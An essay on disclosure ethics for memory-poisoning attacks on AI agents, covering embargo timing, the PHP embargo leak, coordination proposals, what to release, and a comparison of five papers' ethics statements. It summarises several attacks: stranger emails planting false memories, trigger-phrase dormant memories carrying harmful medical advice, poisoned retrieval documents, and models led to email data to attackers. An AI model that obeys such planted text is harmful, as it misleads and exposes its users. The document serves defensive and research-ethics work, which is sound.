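An embargo works best when the vendor can end it by releasing a fix. But memory poisoning exploits a weakness common to many agents, which save text from strangers and later treat it as knowledge. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes four attacks that different research teams published within about ten days in July and argues that all four share one design flaw. One involved Anthropic's browser assistant, which did not check whether a click came from a real person. A vendor can repair that fault, but it is much harder to build a useful agent that reads untrusted text and is never misled by it.

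The available defences also have drawbacks. Piet and colleagues tried one that stopped their assistant from saving anything from sessions in which it had opened the inbox. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and a searchable memory store, the attack success rate fell from 85% to 5%, but the average score on ordinary tasks fell from 99% to 71% because the assistant could no longer recall anything it had learned from email. A vendor might reasonably want time to find a better defence.

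The argument for publishing at once is that waiting gains little when no fix is coming. Users can protect themselves now by switching memory off or checking what it contains, but only if they know about the problem. Other researchers and attackers may find the same weakness, as the cluster of attacks in July suggests. The argument for delay is that most users will never read the warning, while the few people who want to exploit the flaw will read it carefully.

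Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different information. Users need to know that a stranger's email can end up in their assistant's memory and how to check for it, but they don't need a working attack email. The team can publish the general weakness and the protective advice early, and withhold the details of how to attack each product until its vendor has had the usual time to fix it.

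Rehberger did something close to this in 2024. When ChatGPT's memory appeared, he wrote publicly about false memories but waited until after OpenAI's fix to reveal that an attacker could use them to steal every later conversation. This precaution was limited because he had already described the image leak on the same blog, and a capable reader could have combined the two. Before relying on a partial disclosure, a team should check whether the withheld part is already public.

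The 90-day limit still makes sense for the general weakness, but the team should adjust what it expects by day 90. A vendor that cannot prevent poisoning by then can at least show users what their assistant has saved, record where each entry came from and ask for confirmation before saving a contact's details. If the vendor has done none of this, the team has little reason to expect more from another 90 days.

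### How the PHP embargo failed

Telling more vendors about a flaw makes it harder to keep secret. In October 2026 the embargo on two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many of the world's websites, broke down before the fixes were out. Both flaws let attackers run their own code on a server. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes the rush to install the fixes.

The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, had found one of the flaws in 2024 but could not agree on a fix, according to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026). Outside researchers found the flaws in 2026. The security firm Wiz discovered the first on 19 August, according to a timeline quoted by Willison. Another firm, Calif, found a working attack while auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme and asked for an urgent meeting, according to *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities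 and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026).

The project planned to release the fixes on 22 October, 64 days after Wiz's discovery. Poireault (2026) reports in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* that details leaked a day before the scheduled disclosure. The project announced the problem early and brought the release forward by 24 hours. In the confusion, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack. It deleted the video, but copies spread, and according to the account in Willison, this helped others build working attacks sooner.

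Chainguard, which supplies secured versions of open-source software, had shipped the fixes before the embargo ended. Gooding (2026), in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*, reports that the PHP Foundation publicly accused Chainguard of breaking the agreement. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied by citing reports that attackers were already using the flaws. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, finds those reports unconvincing and calls the decision to ship early wrong.

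Lorenc's premise may have been stronger than Barnes allows. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports attempted attacks on 17 October, four days before the official fixes. Even so, a company that learns of attacks during an embargo should take the evidence to the coordinators and ask them to release early. If it ships a fix on its own, it protects its own customers, but anyone can compare the new version with the old one and find the flaw while everyone else still has no fix.

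A flaw is more likely to leak when more organisations know about it. Suppose each organisation has a 2% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 8% with four organisations and about 33% with 20. A team that has found the same memory flaw in 20 products should therefore keep the embargo short and tell each vendor only what it needs to repair its own product.

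The team should also prepare for a leak on the first day. PHP could bring its release forward because the fixes were nearly ready. A vendor with no fix can still prepare a notice telling users how to switch off memory and check it. Everyone involved should know who can decide to publish the notice and how to reach that person at night. The team should keep its demonstration video off public platforms, even as an unpublished draft, until the embargo ends.

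Operators should also look for false entries going back to the day they installed the vulnerable version, rather than only to the date of the leak. The attempts on 17 October suggest that attackers may have found the flaw before the leak.

### A shared form and a coordination centre

Much of this work would be easier if AI companies accepted reports in the same format and shared them with one another. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed both. Its standard form has fields for details such as the system's version, the time of the flaw, the conditions that produced it and the company policy that the behaviour violates. The form covers safety problems as well as conventional security flaws, so a report like Rehberger's first one would not fail merely for being in the wrong category.

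The second proposal is a disclosure coordination centre, which would receive reports and send them to every company that a flaw might affect. This would suit memory poisoning particularly well, because the mail-assistant team would not have to guess which of four companies was at fault or work out which competing assistants had the same weakness.

One objection to an easy reporting form is that it will attract bad reports. A model can produce undesirable answers in many ways, and a security team that receives thousands of examples may miss the serious ones. Asking for a success rate and a clean comparison run would prevent many bad reports, but it would also discourage some ordinary users with real problems.

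A second objection, suggested by PHP's experience, is that a centre holding unrepaired flaws from the whole industry would attract attackers, and sending each report to many companies increases the risk of a leak. The centre could reduce that risk by first asking companies whether they use a certain design, and sending the working details only to those that do.

Shared records also spread mistakes. The OECD monitor's entry on ZombieAgent, labelled "AI generated", states that data theft had already occurred, while Radware describes leaking the data in its own demonstration. Someone using the monitor to count real attacks could easily include a laboratory result. A form for reporting memory flaws should therefore have separate boxes for what the researchers did and what they know attackers have done. It also needs a box for what remains in storage after a fix, which CVE records and general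 AI forms lack.

Companies have adopted parts of the plan. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts attacks on agents that its security team might once have rejected, and HackerOne offers companies a standard safe harbour for AI research. Sharing between vendors has been slower. Tenable, Cisco, Noma and Oasis each reported to the maker of one product, and any other company with the same weakness had to learn about it from the news. A team that finds a memory flaw in several products can do some of the centre's work itself by sending every vendor the same form on the same day and asking CERT/CC to coordinate the replies.

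## Publishing the attack and the ethics statement

After reporting the flaw, the team has to decide how much of its attack to publish. The paper will reach people who want to steal mail as well as those who want to protect it. Readers rely mostly on the ethics statement to learn how the team handled that risk, so it has to be specific enough to check.

### What a team can release

The team can release its findings, a benchmark, its attack code or its working payloads, in any combination.

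The findings are what happened, how often and under what conditions. For the mail assistant, one finding would be that a stranger's email can leave a lasting false note. A benchmark lets other people repeat the measurement. It would contain the invented mailboxes, the user's requests, the scoring program and the logs, with or without the hostile email.

A working payload is the exact text that succeeded in an attack. An attacker can paste it into an email and use it immediately, but a vendor that knows the wording can block it. Attack code stays useful for longer because it can generate new hostile text to replace a blocked payload, perhaps for a different product.

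An inert marker does not make a payload safe to publish. Someone could keep the wording in the team's email that gets the assistant to save a stranger's claim, and replace the imaginary meeting room with a bank account.

### An open release and a limited one

In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that select and rewrite what they store. Their attack plants a memory that stays dormant until a later request contains a particular phrase. They tried it on Hermes Agent with a harmful medical recommendation disguised as the user's own preference. The attack succeeded in 12% of attempts with Claude Opus 4.6, 71% with GPT-5.4 and 100% with three other models.

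The researchers released their code on GitHub. According to their ethics statement, the code is in a "research-oriented form" and they avoided releasing vulnerabilities specific to any one system. Withholding those details limits the release less than it might seem to, because the attack is designed to work on many systems. Anyone who downloads the code gets an attack that succeeded 77% to 89% of the time against a defence that rewrites text before the assistant stores it, which a small vendor might try first.

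One of the paper's most useful findings can be reported without code. The attack succeeded 88% of the time when Claude Opus 4.6 only answered questions using memories that another component had saved, but 12% of the time in the Hermes test, where Claude also decided what to save. The two tests differed in other ways, but a vendor can still learn from them that it matters which model decides what to save.

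Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) were more cautious in *ToxicRAG*. Their attack adds one false document per question to the collection that an AI system searches before answering. The system then gave the attacker's answer to 61% to 91% of the questions, depending on the model and dataset.

They promise to label their examples as synthetic attack content, print the correct answers alongside them and, where practical, keep the examples out of search engines. They will not publish credentials, instructions for getting write access to real collections, or a tool that inserts documents automatically.

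These limits protect well against accidents, such as a false passage from the researchers' website ending up as a source for somebody's chatbot. They protect much less against a deliberate attacker, because a competent programmer could rebuild much of the tool from the paper's stage-by-stage explanation and the prompts in its appendix. A team that decides to withhold something should therefore check that it does not appear in the appendix, the example files or the history of its code repository, which can preserve deleted files.

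### The case for reproducibility

Other researchers can find mistakes in released code that they could not find in a table of results. Leong found the memory bug described earlier while auditing the study's own code, where it appeared in ten scripts. Another of Leong's tests put the attacker's rule directly into the model's instructions and originally allowed only one action per trial. A model that used its action to check its memory could not then send an email, so it looked safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro never emailed the attacker in that version, but did in 82% of trials once it could continue after checking its memory.

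Leong has released the test code, nearly all the logs, the hostile document and the prompts under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Outsiders can now look for further mistakes. They could have found the two known mistakes without the hostile document, since one was in the memory code and the other in the number of actions allowed. This is a reason to release the benchmark even when a team withholds the hostile document.

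Publishing data can be as important as publishing code. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have tested the competing attacks on different samples of questions. Their attack beat the best alternative by at most 11 percentage points, so readers would want to see the question lists before trusting the ranking, and publishing those lists would not help attackers.

A stronger argument for releasing attack code is that defenders need attacks that adapt. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a defence that added optimised warnings to the assistant's instructions. On one set of tests with Kimi K2.6, the original attack planted a false memory in 6.2% of cases. When the researchers let the attack adapt to the defence, the rate rose to 64.6%. A vendor with only the original payload to test with would have thought the defence worked.

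### The case for withholding

Attack code mostly helps people who could not have written it themselves. Xu and colleagues, who studied attacks that keep an agent working after it has finished its task, justify publication partly by arguing that "well-resourced adversaries" could rediscover the method from earlier research. That is probably true, but less capable attackers would gain more from publication.

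The software comes with a policy against using it on production systems without the owner's permission, a limit on the number of steps, and settings that restrict it to red-team use. These precautions could prevent a careless student from running up a large bill, but a determined user can remove them because the package includes the source code. Anyone can also copy the attack templates from the paper.

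Researchers often compromise by waiting for a patch before they release an exploit. This works less well for agent memory, because a patch may leave the general weakness and the entries already stored in place. But withholding the code indefinitely would make it harder for anyone outside the original team to test a proposed defence.

I would publish the findings and the benchmark first, and give the hostile email only to the affected vendors and to researchers who need it to check the result, because the team cannot take back what it has published. The team could publish the email after the vendor has fixed the specific flaw, or after the usual deadline if publication would still do more good than harm.

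A drawback of controlled access is that someone has to decide who counts as a researcher. If the team accepts only requests from university addresses, it will exclude many independent researchers and small companies. Asking for a short test plan and a description of the test environment would be fairer, although an attacker could lie about both.

The choice is harder when the attack method is the paper's main contribution, as it is for Wang and colleagues, because readers need to know whether the method works. Even so, the researchers could first give the code to the conference's reviewers and to developers of defences, then release it publicly some months later.

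### Comparing five ethics statements

An ethics statement on a memory attack should at least explain what the researchers tested, whose systems they used, whom they told and what risk remains. The five papers vary in how fully they cover these points.

| Researchers | What they tested | Whose systems, according to the statement | Whom they told | Risk they acknowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Planted memories that a phrase activates | "Controlled environments", with no owner named | No one mentioned | Attackers could adapt the method |
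| Lu and colleagues | False documents in searchable collections | Local collections, with some models on outside services | No one yet, but they plan to tell maintainers | People could mistake the examples for real sources |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | False memories about a user | A "controlled research setting" | They "checked support channels" at three companies | Attackers could use the methods, and defences have limits |
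| Xu and colleagues | Agents that keep working after finishing | Simulated tools and commercial models | Developers of every proprietary model and agent framework tested | Financial loss and denial of service |
| Leong | Instructions stored in one session and followed later | Simulated companies and standard model services | No one | Some commercially available models sent data to the attacker |

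Lu and colleagues are the most careful about whose systems they used. They kept every false document in their own collections but note that their model calls went through outside services, so they do not describe all of the work as local. Li and colleagues are similarly careful in *Ring-0 by Default*.

Xu and colleagues say they targeted no real external services. They simulated the tools but used real commercial models, and the attack was designed to make those models do more work. Their first experiment alone involved 24,000 attack runs across eight models. They sensibly limited the rate of requests to avoid burdening the providers, but their ethics statement would be clearer if it gave the total number of calls or their cost.

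The largest omission from the ethics appendix by Pulipaka and colleagues is their live tests, which needed an ethics statement more than anything else in the paper. They made 75 attempts on the ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi websites and planted the intended memory in 70 of them. They do not mention these tests in the appendix, or explain there who owned the accounts and whether anyone deleted the memories afterwards.

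The same appendix is vague about disclosure. The researchers "checked support channels" at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to share their findings. That could mean they sent a full report, sent a message nobody answered, or only looked for an address. They do not mention Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, although they had planted memories in its live product too.

Xu and colleagues make the strongest claim about disclosure. They say that before submitting the paper, they shared the attacks and suggested defences with the developers of every proprietary model and agent framework they evaluated. A vendor would want this, but the paper gives no dates, contacts or replies, and its wording does not clearly include the makers of open models such as DeepSeek-R1.

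Lu and colleagues had done less but described it more precisely. They plan to notify the maintainers of affected open-source software before releasing a working attack tool. Because they have not finished doing so, they write that they "do not describe it as completed responsible disclosure". Readers can rely on that statement, but it does not completely excuse publishing before the notification was finished, since the maintainers could have used the warning before the paper explained the method.

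Wang and colleagues do not mention notifying anyone. They may have done so, but readers can't assume they did. Hermes Agent has identifiable developers, and sending them a short message before the code appeared would have taken very little effort.

### The withdrawn claim

An earlier version of *Injection-Execution Dissociation* stated that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had received the findings before publication. In the October 2026 version, Leong withdraws this claim as incorrect and says that no vendor was notified. The withdrawal also appears in a table of changed claims, next to the results that the memory bug had distorted. The ethics statement does not explain how the false claim got into the paper.

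Leong deserves credit for making the correction easy to find, since readers of the old version might otherwise have gone on believing that the companies knew. But the mistake was serious, because reviewers may accept a risky release if they believe vendors have had time to respond.

Leong says the results did not depend on secret knowledge, since other researchers had already described this kind of attack and anyone using the models normally could observe the behaviour. These are good reasons not to insist on a long embargo but poor reasons not to notify vendors, who may know about memory poisoning in general without knowing which of their models send data to an attacker in a particular test.

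Fixing the bug also strengthened the case for Leong to tell the vendors, because several commercial models followed the hostile rule every time in the corrected results.

A claim that the vendor was notified is very hard for readers to check without details. The date of the report, the channel used and a ticket number would make it much easier, since a programme chair could ask the vendor to confirm them. Authors can show this evidence to the chair privately if it would reveal their names to reviewers.

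### What conferences enforce

Conferences have varied in how much they ask authors to say about ethics. Sri Ramulu and colleagues found no discussion of ethics in 839 (about 73%) of the 1,154 papers they read from 2024. Those studies were not necessarily unethical, since a mathematical proof about encryption may affect nobody directly, and authors often leave out ethical discussions they had while planning a study. Some of the 839 papers may also have mentioned vulnerability disclosure, which Sri Ramulu and colleagues recorded separately.

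When authors did discuss ethics, they focused on review board approval, protecting human participants and responsible disclosure. They rarely weighed harms against benefits. This is a problem for memory research, because a board may decide that a study of software has no human participants, and the authors may then have little else to report.

Sri Ramulu and colleagues also interviewed 24 researchers, some of whom had served as reviewers, ethics committee members or programme chairs. The interviewees wanted research to be ethical but differed in the values they considered and the decisions they reached. Different reviewers could therefore treat the same paper differently.

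Conferences have added several checks since the deceptive Linux patches. Reviewers can flag a paper for closer scrutiny, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has a research ethics committee that examines flagged papers. Because the committee sees a paper only after the experiment is over, it can reject the paper or ask for a correction but cannot stop the experiment.

In 2025, USENIX Security began requiring every submission to include an ethics section. Hantke and colleagues studied 99 calls for papers and interviewed 20 researchers. They report that the conference rejected papers over this requirement in the first submission cycle. They also report a worry that authors would treat the section as a formality.

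Both can happen under the same rule. Rejections show authors that the conference is serious, but the easiest requirement to enforce is that the section exists. An author can meet that requirement with a paragraph about responsible research that would fit almost any paper.

For 2026, USENIX required a stakeholder analysis, in addition to its separate clause on live experiments. Authors had to consider particular people and how the work might affect them, which is harder to do with a stock paragraph. For 2027, the conference recommended an ethics appendix instead of requiring one.

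The main argument for requiring an ethics statement is that researchers who have thought least about ethics are the least likely to write about it voluntarily. A common requirement also gives reviewers the same information about every paper, and new researchers learn what to consider before their next study. Judging by the 2024 figures, most authors will probably write nothing without such a requirement.

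The argument against requiring ethics statements is that authors may write them without changing their conduct. Sri Ramulu and colleagues cite research that found professional codes of ethics had no significant effect on people's decisions. A universal rule also takes time from authors whose work poses almost no risk, and a conference may reject sound research because it lacks a statement. Reviewers who read hundreds of routine statements may pay less attention to the few that matter.

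I would make the statement compulsory for papers that test a live service, involve people who have not consented, or release a working attack, and optional for the rest. Authors would sometimes misjudge whether their paper needs one, so reviewers should be able to request it. The memory-attack papers suggest that the rules should also require specific facts. Xu and colleagues wrote a long, well-organised statement but did not state when they contacted the developers.

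### A model statement for the mail assistant

The dates and results in the statement below are invented. In this example, the vendor cooperated, and the team tested a private copy before using its own accounts on the hosted service.

> We tested whether a stranger's email could make the assistant save a false note. We made 200 attempts on our own machines with invented mailboxes. The assistant's model ran on a commercial service, which received about 4,000 requests. On 11 and 12 May 2026, we made five attempts on the hosted assistant, using two accounts that we own. The vendor had agreed to this in writing on 6 May and confirmed that the accounts shared no memory with other customers. Each note named an imaginary meeting room. We deleted every note and found no trace of them a week later, but we cannot inspect the vendor's backups. We sent the vendor a full report on 13 May, and it replied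 on 15 May and changed the product on 2 July. We did not contact the database company because our tests found no fault in its service. Notes saved before 2 July may still affect users, who should check their saved memories. Similar assistants may have the same flaw. We are releasing the mailboxes, scoring program and logs. We will withhold the hostile email until 11 August, 90 days after our report, and then review whether to publish it.

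The statement is under 250 words, so a tight page limit is no reason to leave out the dates. In it, the team also admits that it could not resolve two things, the backups and the older notes. If the vendor had refused to reply, the team should have said so and listed its attempts to make contact.

### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer should not have to judge whether the authors seem responsible. Most of the important claims leave evidence, which the authors can supply with names and passwords removed:

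- **Does the statement cover every system in the results?** Compare the products named in the paper with those in the ethics statement. A live test that appears only in the results needs an explanation.
- **Who owned the accounts, the machines and the memory store?** Look at the account types, the configuration files and the addresses that the test software contacted.
- **Did permission come before the test?** Compare the date of the vendor's message, or of the saved terms, with the first entry in the logs.
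- **How large was the live test?** Count the attempts in the logs and check that the paper reports all of them, including failures.
- **What did the researchers leave behind?** Ask for the memory list from before the test and after the clean-up, with the result of the final check in a new session.
- **Whom did they tell, and when?** Ask for the report's date, the ticket number and any reply. "We contacted the vendor" is not enough if the release depends on it.
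- **Does the release match the promise?** Open the files and search for the text that the authors say they withheld. Check the appendix and older versions of the repository as well.
- **Have the authors changed the statement?** Compare it with earlier public versions, and ask about any claim that has disappeared without an explanation.

Some studies will not have every item. A simulation leaves no notes on anyone else's service, and a small team may have lost a reply or used a web form that gave no ticket number. The reviewer can accept a reasonable explanation for such gaps. If the authors tested a live product and can show neither permission nor a record of what they planted, the reviewer should ask the chair to hold the paper until they can account for both.
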